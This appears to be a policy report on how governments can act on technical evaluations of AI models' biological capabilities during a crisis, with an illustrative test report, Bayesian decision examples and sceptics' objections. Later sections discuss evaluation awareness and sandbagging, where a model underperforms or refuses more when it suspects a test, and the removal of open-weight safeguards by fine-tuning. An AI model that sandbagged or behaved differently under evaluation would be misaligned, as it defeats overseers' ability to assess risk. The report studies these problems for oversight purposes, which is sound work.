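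NTI and Concordia AI plan an exercise in which members of their working group will apply the same finding to decisions about safeguards, deployment and release. They will then examine whether they disagree because they interpreted the evidence differently, assumed different threat models, or used different thresholds. Governments could run the same exercise with their own officials at little cost.

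The rule must also cover a test that cannot be completed, for example because the developer refuses to supply a version of the model without safeguards or the evaluators run out of time. A sensible default is to treat the danger as not ruled out, since otherwise a developer would gain by being slow.

### What already exists

No government appears to have published a protocol for testing AI models in a biological crisis, although some may have unpublished ones. The existing standards are partial, and organisations wrote them for other purposes, mostly for routine tests before release.

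| Source | What it standardises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | What a report on a chemical or biological benchmark discloses | Whether the test was any good; full rules for uplift studies and red-team exercises |
| Taxonomy (Frontier Model Forum) | Names for types of test, by method and subject | Procedures and thresholds |
| Working group of NTI and Concordia AI (August 2026) | Shared terms, a reporting template, and conditions for comparing results, all still in preparation | Tests of particular models; decisions about release |
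| Principles and AEF-1 (SecureBio) | An evaluator's access, funding, autonomy, disclosure and secrecy | Which score is dangerous; what a government should do |
| Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework (Ackerman and colleagues) | How to derive questions from the stages of an attack | Threats other than bacteria, so far; decisions |
| Proposals of December 2024 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security) | A common set of tests for biological AI models | General-purpose models; emergencies |
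| Best-practice document (International Network) | How to choose and run automated tests | Safeguard evaluations, uplift studies and the interpretation of results |

AEF-1 is an AI Evaluator Forum standard for independent evaluators. SecureBio, a member of the forum, helped to write it and has added rules of its own, such as those on private tasks.

The sources fit together fairly well. An evaluator could take the tasks from a framework such as that of Ackerman and colleagues, run them as the International Network advises, follow SecureBio's rules on access and secrecy, and report the results under STREAM. However, none of these documents provides a trigger for an emergency test or links a result to a government's decision. These gaps are understandable, since most of the organisations have no authority over such decisions, but a government cannot simply adopt the documents as they are.

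Most of this work also concerns models that answer questions in words. The Johns Hopkins proposals are now mainly of historical interest, but they address a remaining problem, which is that written questions cannot test a model that produces protein sequences. The centre suggested adapting the performance tests that scientists already use. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, had compared a version trained without data on potentially concerning viral proteins with one trained with it. The restricted version did worse on viral proteins, without much loss on others. The centre recommended turning such comparisons into a ready-made set of safety tests, though it acknowledged that they would not suit every biological model. NTI's working group covers biological models but will not test any itself.

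The US government's guidance is spread over several documents from NIST, few of them final:

- *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, or AI 800-1, comes closest to the subject. Its second public draft (NIST, 2025) has an appendix on chemical and biological misuse. The practices are voluntary. Comments closed in March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed the document as in consultation that December.
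- AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, from the choice of objectives to the reporting of results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026, with comments due by the end of March. When the International Network published its own advice in July, it was still referring readers to that draft.
- AI 800-3 is the statistical report by Keller and colleagues, which NIST published in 2026.
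- AI 200-2 sets out a four-stage method by which an organisation can design its own assessment of any kind of AI system. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) invited comments on the draft until 6 October.

NIST has also started a testing programme that keeps its data hidden from the models before they are tested, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. It begins with models that interpret images as well as text. Keeping the data hidden would suit a biological test too, but none of these documents is a plan for an emergency.

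### A completed report

The report below uses an invented hosted model, Larkspur 3, and invented numbers. The ranges are 95% intervals. The evaluators and officials agreed on everything listed above the results before the test began.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Two independent groups obtained the same worrying laboratory advice from the model. |
| Question | Can the model troubleshoot laboratory work at the level of a trained biologist, and is it better at this than a model anyone can download? |
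| Threat model | A small group with science degrees, little laboratory experience and a modest budget |
| System | Larkspur 3, version of 4 May; reasoning effort "max"; web search on. Capability test with safeguards off, safeguard test with safeguards on |
| Elicitation | 60 staff hours for each model, on 280 tuning questions |
| Tasks | 120 private short-answer questions that neither developer has seen |
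| Comparisons | The strongest open-weight model; 18 biologists with PhDs; 40 science graduates with internet search |
| Marking | Automated, one answer per question in each run; biologists re-marked 120 answers without knowing which model wrote them |
| Runs | Five for each model; the score is the average |
| Decision rule | (a) If the model's whole range is below 35%, treat the capability as absent. (b) If not, and the model leads the open-weight model by 10 points or more, ask the developer to restrict it to vetted users. (c) If neither applies, do not restrict it, and begin an uplift study. In every case, ask for stronger safeguards if more than 5% of prohibited requests succeed. |
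| **Capability result** | **Larkspur 3: 58% (49–67%).** Open-weight model: 55% (46–64%). Lead: 3 points (−4 to 10). Biologists: 52%. Graduates with search: 34% |
| **Safeguard result** | **12 of 200 prohibited requests succeeded: 6% (3–10%).** |
| Quality of marking | Biologists agreed with the automated marks on 91% of the answers. |
| Outcome | Rule (c): no restriction. Begin an uplift study and ask the developer for stronger safeguards. |
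| What officials may conclude | The model answers written troubleshooting questions about as well as trained biologists. The test did not show that it is better than the open-weight model. Its safeguards miss the agreed standard. |
| What officials may not conclude | That the model is safe; that it helps novices succeed in a laboratory; that it played a part in any outbreak; or anything about the planning, materials or release stages of an attack |
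| Expiry | When the developer changes the model, or after 30 days |

A newspaper's accurate report that Larkspur 3 outscored biologists with PhDs would not be grounds for officials to suspend it. The biologists' average comes from only 18 people and lies within the model's range, and nobody has tested whether a person who reads the model's answers can carry them out. Because Larkspur 3 has no clear lead over the open-weight model, restricting it would probably achieve little. This is uncertain, since the range for the lead extends to 10 points, the level at which officials would have asked for a restriction. The lack of a clear lead also doesn't show that either model is safe.

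If the protocol had not specified which configuration of the system to test, hurried evaluators might have tested Larkspur 3 as the public uses it, with safeguards on and reasoning effort at its default. Suppose it then refused many of the questions and scored 25%, with a range of 17–33%. The whole range is below 35%, so under rule (a) officials would have treated the capability as absent and not begun an uplift study.

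If the protocol had not specified the comparison, the evaluators might have compared Larkspur 3 only with graduates using internet search. Its lead would then have been 24 points instead of 3. Under a rule to restrict models at a lead of 10 points, officials would have restricted Larkspur 3 while the open-weight model remained available to anyone.

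## The case for acting on technical assessments

People who want governments to act on technical assessments include staff at CAISI and UK AISI, independent evaluators such as SecureBio, and developers that tie their safeguards to test results. They point out that a minister who receives an alarming report about a model has to suspend it, restrict it or leave it alone, with or without a test result. Their argument requires only that officials decide better with a test result than with just a newspaper story and the developer's word, even if the test doesn't measure the risk of an attack.

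Steph Guerra, who built up NIST's capacity to test AI models before moving to RAND, expects any single measure to fail sometimes. In a RAND podcast (2026), she described a strategy of nine measures that together obstruct an attacker. Under that approach, a test can miss some dangerous models and still be useful if it improves the choice between measures.

### What a test adds to a rumour

An alarming report typically describes what one model told one person. A test puts the same questions to many models, so officials can see whether the model in the news is unusual. SecureBio does this with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts ranging from the most dangerous topics to ordinary biology. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), which covers models from ten developers, most results barely moved between 6 October and 5 November. But one Anthropic model went from answering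 about 37% of the harmless prompts to 57%. If a rumour spread that the company had weakened its biology filters, an official could check whether the model had also begun to answer more of the hazardous prompts. BioTIER tests only refusals, however, so it can't show what a model can do.

Test results can also lead a developer to change a model before release. SecureBio got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With the outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, although previous models had usually refused them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request, and released the model on 17 November. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so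 ordinary users would probably not have got this help even without the change. The change restored a second layer of protection in case the filters fail.

Shared procedures would let governments check claims that they now have to take on trust. In November 2026 the Chinese company Tencent said that its new model, Hy4, was well below the company's own high-risk threshold for biological capability, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo*. A foreign government can't tell how reassuring this is, because Tencent chose both the threshold and the test. If CAISI and UK AISI ran the same tasks with the same settings, each could repeat the other's work and compare Hy4 with models it already knew. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives another reason to involve governments, which is that they know more than companies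 do about the plans and intentions of possible attackers.

Technical assessments can also be fast. If a model fails the easier tasks in a rule-out test after serious elicitation, evaluators can clear it without a long experiment on human participants. Comparing it with an existing model can be quicker still. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) concluded that the model did not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable existing model. Officials could reason in the same way about a new hosted model. If it is no more capable than one whose safeguards they already accept, the same safeguards should be enough. This reasoning doesn't work for an open-weight model, because users can remove its safeguards.

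### How "cannot rule out" works

Developers have acted on biology test results since at least 2025, mostly without proof of danger. At the time, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for catastrophic risks, set capability thresholds for each level of protection. The policy required the higher level if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

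Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed this test, but Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, did not. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) drew on expert red-teaming, virology tasks, knowledge questions and an uplift trial in which people with the model wrote much better plans than people with only the internet. Even with this evidence, Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed the stricter protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). "We at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out," Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

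To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, programs that monitor users' requests and the model's answers and block a narrow class of information about weapons. To prevent theft of the model, it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic had begun preparing these protections before any model needed them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It said that it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

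OpenAI reasoned in much the same way two months later about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for its users. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. The company had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do so, but treated it as High and activated the corresponding safeguards, including refusals and expert review of suspicious requests. One of its researchers said that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). NTI's *Risky Business* recommended this approach to other developers, and OpenAI justified its treatment of GPT-5 in almost identical words.

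The reasoning depends on how much harm a false alarm does. When a developer adds filters to a harmless model, some biologists are wrongly refused, but everybody else can keep working. Even this harm can become large. Fable, the public version of Anthropic's leading model, blocks most biology research tasks, a much wider range than Opus 4's filters did. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut those blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology. Help Net Security (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that blocks fell by about another 40% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. When Fable does block a biology question, an older model answers instead.

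Suspending a model is far more disruptive than adding safeguards, so a government needs a higher probability of danger to justify it. The developers' decisions are therefore a good precedent for adding safeguards on weak evidence, but they offer little support for withdrawing a model from all users.

A decision on paper does not guarantee protection either. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) cites Anthropic's own Risk Report for an 11-month gap in which the company's biological classifiers did not cover exchanges with contractors. A government that accepts a developer's safeguards in response to a test result would also need to check that they are switched on.

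### Where the thresholds stand

By 2026 Anthropic had gone from being unsure whether a model had reached CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, to finding that one had. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. OpenAI also has a level above High, called Critical, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for biological capabilities at each level.

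| Date | Developer | Model | Finding on biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Need for ASL-3 not ruled out |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High, as a precaution |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | CB-1, but not CB-2 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 (three models) | Treated as High |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | CB-1, but not CB-2 |
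| September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | CB-1, but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty" |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Meets the High threshold |

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and Mythos only to vetted users, so the result of a capability test determines who gets which version. This is close to the managed access that participants in the Munich exercise preferred.

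The difficult judgement now concerns novel weapons. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the CB-2 threshold, but called this finding much less clear than for earlier models and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic describes this change as a clarification, but its finding about well-resourced attackers would probably have been harder to reconcile with the old wording, which is a reason for governments to set their own thresholds.

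Evidence about novel weapons also depends more on expert judgement. OpenAI asked two leading pandemic scientists to try to get dangerous new ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, and they found it weak at producing any. Another test measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out alone. But *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had no threshold yet for a worrying result, so officials could not base a decision on the score.

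Rule-out tests at the lower threshold can no longer show that the strongest models fall below it, since the developers of those models already accept that they exceed it. The tests may still show this for weaker models, such as a new open-weight model from a smaller company. Anthropic now relies less on rule-out tests. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the company's shift in February 2026 from pass-or-fail thresholds to overall assessments of risk.

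A case from cybersecurity suggests that being unable to rule out a dangerous capability can be a useful early warning. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. By September, after a fuller assessment, it had concluded that the model did reach that level. This is a single case, and OpenAI made both judgements.

So far, companies mostly apply thresholds they set themselves. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that government agencies or licensed outside organisations carry out mandatory tests, and that regulators be able to block a model's release or even its internal use.

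### An illustration of the decision

A test's value to an official depends on how likely the model was judged to be dangerous before the test, and on the test's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and specificity is the share of harmless models that it does not flag. All the figures that follow are invented.

Suppose officials put the initial probability of danger at 20%, and the test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 are dangerous and 800 are harmless. The test flags 180 of the dangerous models and 160 of the harmless ones. A positive result therefore raises the probability of danger to 180 in 340, or about 53%. The test leaves 660 models unflagged, of which 20 are dangerous, so a negative result lowers the probability to about 3%.

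Suppose also that suspension is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 10%, which means treating a missed dangerous model as nine times as bad as needlessly suspending a harmless one. Without a test, officials should suspend the model, because the probability of danger is 20%. A positive result doesn't change that decision, but a negative result lowers the probability to 3%, which permits release. The test is useful because it can clear a model, even though the probability of danger after a positive result is only slightly above 50%.

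Without a test, officials would suspend 800 harmless models out of the 1,000. With the test, they would suspend 160 harmless models and release 20 dangerous ones. If a needless suspension counts as one unit of harm and a missed danger as nine, the test reduces the total harm from 800 units to 340.

These gains disappear if the test misses too many dangerous models. The specificity is 80% in each row of this table.

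| Sensitivity | Probability of danger after a positive result | Probability of danger after a negative result | Release after a negative result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 3% | Yes |
| 70% | 47% | 8.6% | Yes |
| 50% | 38% | 13.5% | No |

With a sensitivity of 50%, officials should suspend the model whatever the result, so the test can't help them with this decision. If they mistakenly believe the sensitivity is 90% and release the models that pass, they release 100 dangerous ones and the total loss rises to 1,060 units, which is more than it would be with no test.

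The decision also depends on the initial probability. If officials start at 5%, they would leave the model alone without a test, but a positive result changes their decision by raising the probability to about 19%. If they start at 50%, perhaps because of strong intelligence reports, even a negative result from the more sensitive test leaves the probability at 11%, just too high for release.

A second test by an ally can make up for a weak first test, but only if the two tests make different mistakes. With two independent tests of 50% sensitivity, two negative results would lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 9%, which is low enough to permit release. If both countries use the same questions and the same elicitation, they will tend to miss the same dangerous models, and the second result adds much less. Repeating a shared procedure is a good way to catch carelessness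 or dishonesty, but an ally has to use a different procedure to catch a flaw in the procedure itself.

### A sensitivity that nobody knows exactly

The case for acting on a negative result depends on knowing roughly how sensitive the test is. Evaluators cannot measure sensitivity directly, because they have no set of models known to be dangerous. Guerra pointed out to The Irish Times that they also cannot watch somebody use a model to build a weapon. They have to estimate sensitivity from safer experiments, and Jasper Götting of SecureBio told the same newspaper that detecting a jump in biological capabilities would typically require "costly and slow" laboratory work.

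Models that recognise a test make the estimate harder still. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic found Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model did. OpenAI found more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that the newer model deserves a Critical rating in biology, but worries about sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. A test that caught most dangerous models last year might miss more of them now, and evaluators could not tell from its scores alone.

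Supporters can reply that officials cannot avoid estimating sensitivity. In the illustration, a negative result justifies release if sensitivity is above about 64%. Officials who release the model after a negative result are assuming that sensitivity is above this threshold, and those who suspend it anyway are assuming that it is below. A rough estimate with an honest range is better than making either assumption without one. If evaluators can defend a range of 70% to 95%, every value supports release, so greater precision would not change the decision. If their range is 40% to 80%, the probability of danger after a negative result could be anywhere from about 6% to 16%. Officials then know that they need a better test before they lift the suspension.

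## The case for doubting technical assessments

People who distrust technical assessments disagree about what is wrong with them. Some biologists and AI researchers think tests exaggerate the danger, because a model that writes good answers doesn't supply the materials, skill and laboratory that an attacker needs. Some biosecurity experts worry that tests miss the danger, because evaluators ask too few questions or the wrong ones, or test a model that users will later alter. Several former officials think a government should focus mainly on attackers, DNA suppliers, disease surveillance and vaccines, whatever the model scores.

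These doubts lead to different policies. A minister who thinks tests exaggerate risk will tend to leave the model alone after a high score, while one who thinks tests miss risks will hesitate to clear it after a low score. A minister who thinks the model is the wrong thing to test will spend the first hours of the crisis on something else.

### Good answers and failed experiments

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the public evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and concluded that the models available in December 2024 posed no immediate biological risk. Four of the thirteen researchers worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which strict rules could hurt. The others came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

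Their argument begins with the chain of steps between a malicious idea and the release of a living agent. A language model can help with information and planning, which come early in the chain. They found four experiments on this kind of help. One, with about ten students, suggested that chatbots would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but it had no comparison group using the internet. RAND's experiment with 45 people and OpenAI's with 100 both included such a group, and neither found a statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without full details. The samples were small, so the experiments could have missed a modest effect. The same contractor worked on three of the four.

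The later steps require trained people, equipment and materials. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study linking better information to success at these steps. They report that OpenAI took a similar view at the time, judging that its o1 models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because the models could not replace hands-on laboratory skills.

Peppin and colleagues were also sceptical about biological AI models. These tools needed skilled users and depended on expensive, scattered data, and even AlphaFold's predictions worked less well in drug design than experimentally measured structures. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain, concentrate on models built for biology, and stop relying on tests without a sound threat model. They limited their conclusion to the models available at the time and said that dismissing the risk altogether would be irresponsible.

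Some biologists still hold the core of this view. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, said that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, pointed out that people who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. This is a serious problem for written tests, because an examiner who knows the right answers can credit the model for them, while a novice has to act on the wrong answers as well.

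Anthropic's own tests partly supported her view. Its Mythos and Opus models helped PhD-level biologists work faster and write better protocols than colleagues who had only the internet, but every protocol contained an error that would have made the experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage experts who proposed unworkable ideas.

### Which premises have weakened

The claim that chatbots add little to an internet search has held up least well. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), describes RAND's null result as significant but dated, because the experiment used models from 2023. It cites a 2026 study in which novices with language models were more than four times as accurate on written and computational biology tasks as novices with only the internet. It also describes an exercise from Anthropic's June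 2026 system card, in which pairs of generalist biologists used the company's models to design protocols. Expert graders rated the results as comparable to specialists' work or better. In one task, the graders estimated that about 16 hours of work with the model would have taken 40 to 95 working days without it.

The claim that biological AI models need expert users is weaker too. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that agents built on language models can carry out initial interactions with these tools. That could reduce the expertise required, but operating a tool falls well short of producing a working design. The RAND team recommends testing the agents' design abilities separately.

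The claim about hands-on work has held up best. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues still count tacit knowledge and laboratory skill as significant barriers, and novices in a 2026 laboratory trial got no significant uplift from the models. But Joe Torres, who helped run the trial, told the Hindustan Times that newer models seem to make fewer of the plausible mistakes that misled his participants. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects people with advanced biology degrees to be more likely to benefit from a model. Attackers can also buy some of the skill from companies that run experiments for clients and, increasingly, from automated "cloud laboratories". The case that tests exaggerate the risk is therefore still fairly strong for novices working alone, but weaker for people with training or money.

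In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) respond to the mismatch between tests and attacks by calling for benchmarks that follow the main elements of a successful attempt. They add that better benchmarks may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### Questions nobody thought to ask

David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist whose findings led one developer to add safeguards, was disturbed partly because the chatbot answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask", as SFist quotes him telling the New York Times. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has tested AI systems for years, told the newspaper that some chatbots combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning for an attack, and other researchers confirmed this.

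Both warnings suggest ways a standardised test could miss something, although neither is specifically about such tests. A fixed set of questions covers only what its designers thought of, and the usual marking scheme does not score help that nobody requested. Relman and Esvelt's own evidence could instead overstate the risk. It comes from conversations with no comparison group, so it cannot show uplift, and the developers replied that the information was already public. The evidence is better used to decide what to test next.

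The planning that Esvelt describes is also the part of an attack that evaluators understand least. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of weapons development is less well understood, and most evaluations concentrate on whether a model can guide people through laboratory work. Yet bad planning has limited past attacks. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and might have killed hundreds if it had organised the release better. A model that scores badly on a virology test could still be good at logistics.

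Testing models one at a time can also miss a danger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a June 2025 discussion among more than 50 experts. Some noted that capabilities relevant to biology often come from a whole system, in which a user links several tools or moves between models. One participant complained that the research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models created in 2022.

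Elicitation can be weak partly because evaluators make too few attempts. Suppose that a model produces a dangerous, usable answer in one attempt out of 100. Evaluators who make 50 attempts have about a 60% chance of never seeing it, because 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.6. Determined users who make 1,000 attempts would see it about ten times. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection still applies, because these users would need to recognise the answer, but trained biologists might be able to.

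Evaluators who find nothing can at least report an upper limit on the success rate. If 300 independent attempts all fail, evaluators can be about 95% confident that the success rate for that kind of attempt is below 1%. This limit does not apply to methods they have not tried.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. A model sometimes remarks in its written reasoning that the prompt looks like an evaluation. Anthropic and OpenAI have both found more signs of evaluation awareness in their recent models (discussed in the previous section). Such a remark does not prove that the model's answers changed.

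If a model's awareness of being evaluated affects its behaviour, the model can look safer than it is. In a capability evaluation, it may perform below its ability. In a safeguard evaluation, it may refuse requests that it would grant to an ordinary user. A high capability score remains informative because a model cannot deliberately show a skill it lacks, though it may have memorised the answers. Evaluation awareness therefore mainly undermines reassuring results, which officials need if they want to clear a model.

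Evaluators can look for the effect by presenting the same requests in different settings. Suppose a model refuses 98% of prohibited requests in a plain list, but only 85% of the same requests inside long, realistic research projects. The 13-point gap would suggest that the plain list overstates how well the safeguards work, although the model might find the longer prompts harder to judge. Finding no gap would not rule out the effect, because the realistic version may still have looked artificial.

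To check a capability score, evaluators can train a copy of the model further on similar tasks and see whether the score rises more than the extra training should explain. This takes time and access to the model's parameters.

### A model that changes after the test

Users can modify an open-weight model, so the version they use may differ from the one evaluators tested. The open-weight models whose safeguards RAND found easy to remove were roughly as capable as the leading models.

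Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. They often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), even harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it reaches only those who choose to install it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that a worst-case assessment has to consider what a model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Evaluators can partly assess this by removing the safeguards from a copy of the model, training it on relevant material and testing it. The results apply only to the training budget and data they used, and someone with more of either may produce a more dangerous model.

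Few developers appear to meet even a basic evaluation standard. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most met none.

Developers can make models harder to modify. The *Singapore Consensus* cites a 2025 experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's original training data. The model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as models with protections added after training. The best methods for making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge withstood only a few hundred steps of adversarial training. Evaluators could reasonably be more reassured by a low score from a model trained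 on filtered data, if they can verify the filtering.

Current tests may not justify an open release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that existing methods do not yet give enough confidence to support decisions to withhold models. The *Frontier Open-Weight* framework says that nobody has set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models, so evaluators have no agreed pass mark. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that open-weight releases are irreversible, which makes a mistaken clearance worse. In the previous section's illustration, a missed danger counted as nine times as bad as a needless suspension, and officials acted above a 10% probability of danger. If irreversibility makes a miss 27 times as bad, they should block the release above about 3.6%, so a negative test result has to be much more convincing to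 justify release.

This reasoning can go too far. If no negative result could ever reassure officials, they would have to restrict every model that writes text. People who think tests miss dangers need to say which test, with how much elicitation and modification of the model, would change their minds.

### One test, two errors

In 2024 Stephen Casper, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued alongside Peppin and others that little could be learned from tests about real attacks. In 2026 Casper, Paskov and two other researchers argued that developers were testing open-weight models inadequately. The two positions are compatible, because a test can exaggerate the help a model gives at one stage of an attack and miss the help it gives at another.

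The table uses the invented attacker from the first section, who must get through four stages. The evaluators ask only laboratory questions. The model answers them as well as an expert, so officials assume it will give the attacker nearly an expert's success rate.

| Stage | Chance of success without the model | What officials infer from the test | True chance with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 50% | 50% | 90% |
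| Materials | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Laboratory work | 5% | 50% | 6% |
| Release | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| **Whole attempt** | **0.4%** | **4%** | **1.7%** |

The test exaggerates the risk, as the sceptics say. The attacker cannot carry out most of the laboratory advice, and the overall chance is less than half of what officials infer. But the test also misses a danger, as others fear, because the model more than quadruples the attacker's chances, mostly by helping with planning and release, which the test did not cover. If officials corrected only the laboratory figure, they would put the overall chance at about 0.5%, which is too low.

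The two errors will not reliably cancel out. Suppose another model gives the same help with planning and release but fails the laboratory questions. Officials would infer that the attacker's chance of success was still 0.4%, when it had risen to about 1.4%.

A test can also err in opposite directions for different attackers. A best-of-five score overstates how much a model helps a novice, while an average may understate how much it helps a biologist.

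The arguments of Peppin and colleagues and of Relman and Esvelt suggest what each group would advise a minister on the first day, though neither has published such instructions. If a hosted model had scored at expert level, Peppin and colleagues, the sceptics, would leave it available, ask which stage of an attack its answers would make easier, and demand a comparison with internet search. Relman and Esvelt, who think that tests miss dangers, would ask the developer to tighten the model's filters the same day, even if the first score was low, and have testers probe planning as well as laboratory work. If the model was open-weight, they would warn DNA suppliers and begin testing modified copies, since recalling it would be impossible.

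For a hosted model, tighter filters are probably the better choice for the first few days, since the developer can loosen them later. The sceptics' advice is a stronger argument against suspending the model, which would need evidence that the model helps attackers with the tasks they fail at.

### Looking beyond the model

Even a perfect test of a model would not show who wants to misuse it. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that having the skills to use a biological weapon doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use one. Officials need other sources of evidence about intent. For example, Anthropic recently disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its models and banned the accounts, and no capability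 evaluation would have identified those users.

RAND's layered strategy of August 2026 gives model testing a limited place. Its nine measures aim to manage access to information, keep materials such as synthetic DNA from attackers, detect misuse early, and respond to an attack and trace it quickly. Owens (2026) writes in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that the strategy treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. Steph Guerra, the strategy's lead author, told RAND that a model's safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow a state with a weapons programme. She said early detection and attribution might. Shenk and colleagues reported that players in RAND's virus exercises had faced a similar choice between restricting models and concentrating on particular actors.

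Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call evaluation a "lagging" indicator of what models can do, and they organise their whole strategy around resilience. Threatening to punish attackers works badly if nobody can identify them, and denying access works badly if the tools are already widespread. They cite an estimate that only 3% of biological AI models have any safeguards, and note that Google DeepMind restricted AlphaFold 3 at first but released its code and parameters within six months, after scientists protested.

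They would instead make attackers less confident that an attack will succeed, spread or bring any advantage. Their proposals include monitoring wastewater for pathogens, a trust fund that releases money automatically in an emergency, and a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government can call on. These measures would also help against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. Covid-19 caused at least 7 million reported deaths, so the investment could be worthwhile even if nobody used AI in an attack.

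Resilience has its own weaknesses. Surveillance produces false alarms too. BioWatch, a US programme for detecting biological agents in cities, lost trust because harmless natural microbes kept setting it off, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Deterrence may fail against a group that wants destruction for its own sake, although faster treatment would still save lives. A government that has neglected its laboratories and stockpiles cannot build them in the first week of an emergency.

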